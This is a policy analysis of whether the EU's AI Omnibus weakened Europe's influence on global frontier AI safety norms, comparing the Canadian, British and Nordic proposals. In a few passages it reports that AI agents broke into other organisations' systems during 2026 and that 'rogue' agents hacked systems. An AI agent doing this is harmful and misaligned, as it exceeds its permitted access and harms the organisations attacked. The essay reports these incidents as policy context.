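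The Financial Stability Board has no legal power over banks. It monitors risks, agrees standards and reviews whether its members have adopted them, while national supervisors oversee the banks. This works without a treaty, which could appeal to governments that don't want a new regulator. The comparison is limited, though, because the Financial Stability Board does not inspect individual banks, whereas Canada's board would examine individual models. It would need testers, and developers or their governments would have to agree to give it access to unreleased models.

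By December, the board still did not exist. Solomon told reporters that it needed to be set up very quickly because AI safety and cybersecurity were urgent (Karadeglija, 2026, *AI minister says need for global tech stability board is urgent*).

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to reach an agreement it calls the Manchester Compact. Prime Minister Andy Burnham said on 30 November that its central principle is that humans must always keep control of AI systems (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. It appears to be a set of principles for governments to endorse, and would not create an institution like the one Canada wants.

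Burnham has presented Britain as an "honest broker", according to *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency* (Stanciuc, 2026). That role may help explain why he did not sign the Nordic call, which Washington was unlikely to support. In November, however, Britain and Norway signed the non-binding *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (Cabinet Office, 2026), agreeing to look for ways their initiatives could reinforce international cooperation.

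| Proposal | Main idea | Public backing | Closest match in EU rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnish and Norwegian call | Testing, shared incident reports and possibly a new international institution | 20 countries and von der Leyen at launch | Outside evaluation under the Code, incident reports under Article 55 |
| Technology Stability Board | International evaluation of models before release | Canada, which is seeking G7 and G20 partners, and several AI policy groups | The AI Office's power to evaluate models, though the EU does not approve releases |
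| Manchester Compact | Common principles, led by human control | Britain, which is seeking G20 agreement | Incident reporting and outside evaluation |

These similarities don't prove that Europe was the source, because American state laws also require incident reports and developers had promised governments many of the same safety practices at the Seoul summit. Some of the same people were involved, however. Yoshua Bengio, who helped lead the drafting of the Code's safety chapter, addressed the UN Security Council in the week of the Nordic call, according to The Canadian Press' *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI* (2026).

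### Whether the retreat cost Europe credibility

A government considering costly rules has reason to look at how the proposer treats its own. A proposer that dropped its rules under pressure from industry might do the same with an international agreement. If it delayed them because they were hard to implement, they may not work well anywhere. The EU's official explanation for the Omnibus is late standards and heavy compliance costs, which gives other governments reason to doubt that the rules are workable.

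No negotiator or diplomat appears to have said publicly that the Omnibus weakened the EU's position. The closest evidence is a New York Times article of 27 September, based on more than 20 interviews and summarised by Uuk. It found that the AI Act had gone from a blueprint to a cautionary tale, and mentioned the delay, fears about competitiveness, and shortages of enforcement staff and money. This supports the idea that the reputation of the Act as a whole has suffered, even though the EU kept the rules on frontier models. But it is the judgement of two journalists and doesn't show that any government changed its mind.

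The Nordic call is some evidence against a serious loss of EU credibility. Twelve non-EU countries signed a text alongside von der Leyen calling for much of what European law requires. But signing required little of them, and the EU supported the initiative but was not its author.

Canada and Britain are better counterexamples. Canada let its AI bill lapse and Britain never passed a general AI law, yet both have put forward prominent proposals. If governments needed strict rules at home to be taken seriously, both would be in a weaker position than the EU. But neither has yet persuaded other governments to accept binding commitments, so it is too early to know whether domestic law matters for securing them.

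Weak enforcement could damage Europe's negotiating position more than the Omnibus, because it affects the same models that the negotiations cover. Axel Voss, an ally of von der Leyen in the European Parliament, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like. The Commission would find it hard to ask other countries to agree to international verification if it had never verified a developer's claims itself.

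Other countries' decisions also affect Europe's willingness to regulate. According to the New York Times, von der Leyen and her commissioners had not decided whether to tighten regulation, partly because of the cost to Europe if other countries did not follow. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that the British government similarly wants international agreement before it introduces its own AI law, despite pressure from Parliament. Governments that wait for one another may end up with neither an agreement nor new domestic rules.

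### Whether it made Europe easier to agree with

Looser rules could help the EU in negotiations by bringing its position closer to other countries' or by giving it a concession to trade. Both effects are plausible in general, but there is little evidence for either in this case.

The EU could sign an international agreement weaker than the AI Act without changing the Act, provided the agreement set minimum standards and let each government be stricter at home. The EU's stricter rules would become an obstacle if the United States insisted that compliance with American rules also count as compliance in Europe. Even then, the relevant rules would be those for AI models, which the Omnibus barely changed.

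As a concession, the Omnibus seems to have gained Europe nothing in negotiations on global AI safety rules. Two months after the amendment took effect, Trump rejected international control of AI altogether in a speech at the UN. Delaying European rules on exam scoring or credit checks does not address his objection to international control.

Stan (2026), in *EU tech chief says AI guardrails are coming to the US anyway*, reported in early September that Virkkunen expected the United States to reach the same protections as the EU through its courts and state laws. She has an interest in presenting European rules as the eventual norm, but the laws in California, New York and Illinois partly support her prediction. If she is right, the EU can wait and has less reason to make concessions.

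### Spreading practice without a treaty

Government testing bodies are already cooperating on a smaller scale. Their network began in 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes and is now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Christoph lists its members as Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the UK and the US. The US, France, Japan, the UK and South Korea were all absent from the Nordic call. China is not a member of the network.

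The network works on how to test models and report the results. A regulator who sees only a test score cannot tell whether a model lacks dangerous knowledge or just refuses to share it. For example, two evaluators might each report that a model failed 90% of tasks related to biological weapons, but one tested the public product, which refuses dangerous requests, and the other tested a version without safeguards. The first result may show only that the refusals work, while the second suggests that the model lacks the knowledge.

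Christoph therefore wants the network to agree on the minimum contents of an evaluation report. Each report would cover the model version, the access the evaluators had, how they tried to draw out the model's abilities, their statistical methods, the hazards they tested for and the known limitations. Countries would not have to accept one another's conclusions or agree on how much risk is too much.

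Some of this work was already under way in February 2026. The network's workshops in late 2025 had shown growing agreement on what testers should disclose, but not on how flexible reports should be or how to assess whole systems. Britain, the network's coordinator for 2026, had promised to document best practice that year. In its draft guidance, the Commission also sought to align incident reports with a common OECD framework so that officials in different countries could compare incidents.

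Countries are also making bilateral arrangements. Britain and Norway said in a November statement that they plan to share methods for testing and evaluating AI. Britain has a similar understanding with Germany, according to AISI's *UK-Germany Joint Statement on advanced AI safety and security*.

Technical cooperation avoids the American objection to global control because it leaves each government free to decide what to do with the results. For the same reason, it cannot make a developer submit a model for testing. The EU's AI Office does have that power. If it asked for reports in the network's format, developers would have to produce evidence that other members could read. The Act's confidentiality rules would still limit what the Commission could share, so other governments would often have to ask the developer for a copy.

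## Whether Europe recalibrated or weakened the norm

The EU's looser rules at home have not visibly hurt its negotiators, but the harm critics expect would take longer to appear. They think companies and governments learned from the Omnibus that the EU will loosen its rules under pressure. Defenders reply that the EU adjusted one timetable to make the law workable, and other critics say it did not fix the Act's real faults. Political scientists who study international norms have found that disputes about how to apply a norm damage it much less than disputes about whether it is right. Most European criticism is about application, so by that test it has done little harm to the frontier safety norm so far, though repeated delays could change that.

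### The case for recalibration

The law firm Lewis Silkin summed up this view when it called the AI changes in the Commission's November 2025 proposal "calibration, not capitulation". It thought the claim that a "Washington effect" was replacing the Brussels effect was overstated. The firm argued that strict enforcement was never going to start immediately, because standards and guidance were unfinished and national authorities still had to hire and train staff. Under the GDPR, too, large fines came only after long investigations. If the firm is right, the delay deprived people of little protection that they would have had in 2026.

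The Commission presents loosening rules and enforcing them as parts of the same job. Its November 2026 publication, *Executive Vice-President Virkkunen updates Council and Parliament on simplification, implementation and enforcement*, covers both the Omnibus and penalties against online platforms. AFP reported in *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?* (2026) that the EU considered the AI Act powerful enough to protect Europeans.

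Recalibration could also help European rules spread. A country that copied the original high-risk duties would have adopted requirements that companies had no agreed way to meet. In Bradford's terms, the EU gave up some stringency to gain regulatory capacity. This is reasonable only if the EU uses the extra time to finish the standards and staff its authorities.

Foreign companies still pay attention to the Act. An opinion article in The Brussels Times cites a Thomson Reuters Foundation analysis of almost 3,000 companies. Nearly half of those that mention the Act in their disclosures have headquarters outside the EU, most often in the United States. But a company can mention a law without changing what it does, and very few of the companies analysed can be frontier developers. Without an earlier figure, it is also unclear whether the Omnibus changed companies' interest in the Act.

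### The case for erosion

In AlgorithmWatch's *The AI Omnibus*, nine civil-society groups, including Amnesty International and European Digital Rights, call the process a "dangerous precedent". They argue that if the EU can reopen a law before it applies, powerful companies will treat the implementation period as a second chance to weaken rules they dislike. They also fear that Europe's example will encourage a global race to the bottom.

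Suppose, for example, that preparing for a new duty costs a company €10 million and missing the deadline would cost it €15 million. If the company is sure the deadline will hold, it prepares. If it sees a 40% chance of postponement, the expected cost of waiting is only €9 million (60% of €15 million), so it waits. If many companies do the same, few are ready when the deadline approaches, which gives the EU a reason to postpone it.

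Frontier developers have less to gain from waiting, because their duties already apply. The example fits duties the EU has not yet written, such as an explicit rule on testing unreleased models.

PISM argues that the Brussels effect loses much of its force when the EU compromises its own laws, and that the United States, China and others may set the norms instead. Kevin Allison and Venesa Rugova, writing for CEPA soon after the Commission's proposal, described a "Washington Pull" towards America's more permissive approach. They were more cautious than PISM and did not settle whether Europe was responding mainly to its own economic worries or to American threats. According to Uuk's summary, The New York Times described the Act as a cautionary tale, which suggests that the idea of a European failure has reached a wide audience.

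These critics have a stronger case on fundamental rights than on frontier safety. The safeguards AlgorithmWatch and its partners describe as weakened relate to high-risk systems, public registration, machinery and sensitive personal data. PISM says the largest American providers benefit most, which may be true of companies that sell hiring or credit-scoring tools. But it treats the Act as a single scale of risk and does not discuss the separate rules for general-purpose models. For frontier safety, the erosion argument therefore depends almost entirely on the precedent.

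The pressure that led to that precedent may also continue. The Next Web's opinion article *Europe is dismantling its own rulebook to compete with America* cites a 2024 paper in which Bradford argued that strict digital regulation does not explain Europe's technological lag. She blamed a fragmented digital market, shallow capital markets, harsh bankruptcy laws and immigration rules that make it harder to attract talent. If she is right, the Omnibus will not close the gap with the United States, and the demand for further deregulation will return.

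### The view that the Omnibus changed too little

In her Verfassungsblog critique, Vera Lúcia Raposo argues that the Act's problems lie in its design. She supports the ban on nudification apps because it fixes a specific, demonstrable problem, and wishes the EU had written the rest of the Omnibus the same way. In her view, rules too complex to apply consistently protect rights poorly and favour companies with the money and lawyers to deal with them.

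One of her examples concerns frontier models, where she argues that few developers can judge with confidence whether a model has crossed the computing threshold. This is a modest problem for the companies that train the largest models, which keep records of their own computing power, but a bigger one for a regulator that has to rely on those records. Her criticism therefore supports the demand in November's open letter to EU leaders for a way to verify what companies declare.

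Many businesses are dissatisfied for a different reason. Politico interviewed 17 companies, consultancies and trade bodies, and a common complaint was that the EU is good at writing rules and bad at removing them (Stan, 2026, *Europe's red-tape bonfire has pleased almost no one*). The interviews covered simplification across the economy, including energy and chemicals, so they are better evidence of general impatience than of any view on frontier AI.

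In the United States, Mike Masnick of Techdirt went further, writing that the Act was aimed at a threat that "never really materialized". He was discussing the duty to mark AI-generated content. His argument would be hard to extend to frontier safety after a summer in which AI agents broke into other organisations' systems.

### A test from the study of norms

Political scientists have long disagreed about whether criticism weakens or sustains a norm. Deitelhoff and Zimmermann (2018) argued in *Things We Lost in the Fire* that it depends on the kind of dispute. In a dispute over application, people accept the norm but disagree about what it requires in a particular situation. In a dispute over validity, they reject the norm itself, which often weakens if the dispute continues.

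The ban on torture illustrates the difference. A government that denies that an interrogation method counts as torture is disputing how the ban applies, while one that defends torture as a legitimate tool is disputing whether the ban is valid. Even if the first government is lying, it still concedes that torture is wrong.

*International Norm Disputes* (Zimmermann, Deitelhoff and colleagues, 2023) adds that norms stay robust under disputes about their application only if those disputes do not become permanent. In the book's contemporary cases, challengers moved on to attacking a norm's validity when they saw international institutions as procedurally unfair. In the historical cases, the challengers' relative power mattered.

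The table applies this test to statements about AI in Europe and the United States.

| Who | Position | What it disputes |
|---|---|---|
| Parliament and Council, 2026 | High-risk duties should wait because standards are late | Timing of rules outside the frontier safety norm |
| 46 European chief executives, 2025 | The EU should pause the Act for two years, including its duties for models | Application: when the duties start |
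| Anthropic, February 2026 | A developer need not stop training if its rivals carry on | Application: what competition excuses |
| President Trump, September 2026 | There should be no "globalist scheme" to control AI | Application: who may enforce the norm |
| Gabriele Mazzini, the Act's principal drafter | Perhaps the law should not regulate AI technology at all | Validity of binding rules |
| President Trump, by October 2026 | Existential risk from AI is a "hoax" | Validity of one reason for the norm |

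Most of these positions leave the frontier safety norm intact. Even Trump's "hoax" remark, which Uuk reported, challenges only part of the norm's basis, since someone can dismiss the risk of human extinction and still want developers to test models for cyberattack capabilities. Trump also accepts some of the norm in practice through his accord with AI companies.

The clearest dispute about how to apply the norm was among signatories of the Code. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #109* (Uuk, 2026) describes a July 2026 meeting about "marginal-risk" clauses, under which a developer could consider releasing an unsafe model if competitors had begun doing so. The AI Office said that companies could use such clauses only in exceptional circumstances, with evidence and procedural safeguards. A clear answer like this could strengthen the norm by settling what it requires. But if developers and the AI Office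 never agree on what counts as exceptional, the clauses could become a routine excuse for releasing unsafe models.

The test has two weaknesses here. First, people can present an objection to a rule itself as a complaint about its timing. A company that wants the Act repealed may ask for a delay because a delay is easier to win, and nobody can tell from the request alone which it wants. A second postponement of the high-risk rules, after the standards were ready, would be much stronger evidence of rejection than the first was.

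Second, the theory covers international norms, such as the ban on torture, that governments had usually held for some time. The frontier safety norm is only a few years old and depends mainly on companies. It may be more fragile because developers have had little time to make it routine.

The findings on power and fairness suggest that outright rejection by the US government would damage the norm more than European critics could, because most frontier developers are American. Allison and Rugova note that the Trump administration already regards the EU's platform and competition laws as protectionist. If the Commission formally investigated OpenAI or Anthropic, the administration could extend that complaint to the frontier rules, however strong the Commission's case.

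### What each reading predicts

Few of the people who hold these views have made specific forecasts. The table sets out what each view implies.

| | Recalibration | Erosion | Changed too little |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Later deregulation** | The EU spares the model rules and starts the high-risk duties in December 2027 | The EU delays the high-risk duties again, then loosens the model rules | The EU has to reopen the Act because the same problems return |
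| **Enforcement** | The Commission goes beyond letters when it needs to | The Commission avoids costly confrontations | Disputes over unclear terms slow down cases |
| **Developers' commitments** | They stay at least as strict as the Code | They weaken, and companies cite Europe's retreat | Large developers cope and smaller ones struggle |
| **Foreign laws** | Countries copy the revised Act | Countries delay or drop similar laws | Countries write simpler laws of their own |

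All three views are compatible with more simplification, so its continuing does little to show which is right. The better test is whether simplification extends to the rules for AI models.

### Simplification after the Omnibus

The Commission plans to continue simplifying EU rules. By November 2026 it had proposed 12 omnibus packages, which could save €22.3 billion a year in administrative costs, according to *Commission work programme 2027* (European Commission, 2026). The Commission promises in the programme to look for more simplification in "the transport, housing and digital areas". In *EU-kommissionen fortsätter förenklingsarbetet på det digitala området*, the Swedish business federation Svenskt Näringsliv welcomed the explicit mention of digital rules. Virkkunen intends to pursue a "regulatory deep cleaning" of digital law. *EU to continue its simplification efforts in 2027* (Bonini,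 2026) reports that the Commission also withdrew 18 legislative proposals. The Commission cited a lack of support in Parliament and the Council, much the same reason it gave for withdrawing the AI Liability Directive a year earlier.

The Commission is conducting a wider review, the Digital Fitness Check, which it announced together with the Omnibus. The review examines the combined effect of the EU's digital laws and how well they support competitiveness. Lewis Silkin quotes the Commission as saying that further adjustments would follow in the second half of its term, which begins in mid-2027. The Next Web names the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act as potential targets. The Commission had also scheduled a review of how the AI Act was working for the third quarter of 2026, according to techUK's *eu commission announced 2026 work programme*.

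The timing helps anyone who wants another delay, because the Commission may be proposing changes to digital law in the same months that companies are preparing for the high-risk duties due in December 2027. The review's focus on competitiveness also helps them, because a safety duty's cost to a company is much easier to measure than an accident that did not happen.

The Commission is still proposing new digital rules. On 11 November 2026 it presented a Digital Fairness Act covering manipulative website design, addictive features and unfair personalisation (Pliauškaitė, *Notes from the IAPP Europe*). It paired the proposal with a Simplification Directive (European Commission, *Digital Fairness Act*). This combination fits the Commission's account of its own policy better than it fits a general retreat from regulation.

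Most proposals on frontier models in late 2026 were for stricter rules, such as liability provisions, explicit coverage of tests on unreleased models and independent verification of companies' claims. There seems to have been no prominent proposal in those months to cut the duties of systemic-risk model providers. The work programme lists "rogue artificial intelligence agents" hacking other systems among the year's dangers, alongside Russian attacks and wildfires.

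CEPA expects frontier labs to benefit from one proposal in the data half of the Commission's November 2025 package, but that proposal concerns privacy. It would let AI developers cite "legitimate interest" as a legal basis for processing personal data.

So far, deregulation has not reached the model rules, as the recalibration view predicted. But it was an awkward time to ask for looser rules on frontier models, only a few months after the Hugging Face breach. The erosion view is about what happens once the alarm has passed, so the Fitness Check will test it better.

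### Why cause and effect are hard to separate

Even a clear change in the frontier safety norm would be hard to attribute to the Omnibus. The news of the Hugging Face breach, the Omnibus and the Commission's enforcement powers all arrived within three weeks in the summer of 2026. Any comparison of developers' conduct before and after that summer would reflect the effects of all three, as well as those of California's new law, the White House accord and intense competition between developers.

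The incidents made stricter safety practices easier to defend, while competition gave companies a reason to loosen them. If the norm looks about as strong in December 2026 as it did a year earlier, the Omnibus may have had no effect, or the incidents may have offset any weakening it caused. Enforcement is hard to interpret for the same reason. Euronews described the laboratory incidents as the first test of the AI rules, so nobody knows how firmly the Commission would have acted without them.

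The American political climate may have encouraged both Brussels to postpone rules and developers to relax their promises. The two could then have happened together without either causing the other, which complicates critics' attempts to connect them. Secretary of State Marco Rubio told American diplomats to lobby against the EU's digital rules, and Washington reportedly considered sanctions on European officials who had helped write them, according to CEPA.

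Researchers lack the comparison case they would normally look for, such as a similar market that kept its original timetable. The leading American developers cannot serve as comparisons because they face the same European rules and compete with one another. Meta differs because it refused to sign the Code, but it did so months before the Commission proposed the Omnibus.

The EU delayed the Act's high-risk rules but kept its model rules, which seems to allow a useful comparison. Researchers could check whether sellers of hiring software became less careful while frontier developers did not, which would help measure the delay's direct effect. This would not settle whether the delay eroded the norm, because critics claim that it also changed how frontier developers see European rules. If they are right, frontier developers are not an unaffected comparison group.

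The most informative period is probably the eight months between the Commission's proposal in November 2025 and the Hugging Face breach, when companies knew the EU was retreating but had not yet seen the summer's incidents. Anthropic loosened its policy in those months, apparently without citing the Omnibus. Internal company documents could show whether developers expected the EU to back down, and the Commission might obtain some of them if it opens formal investigations.
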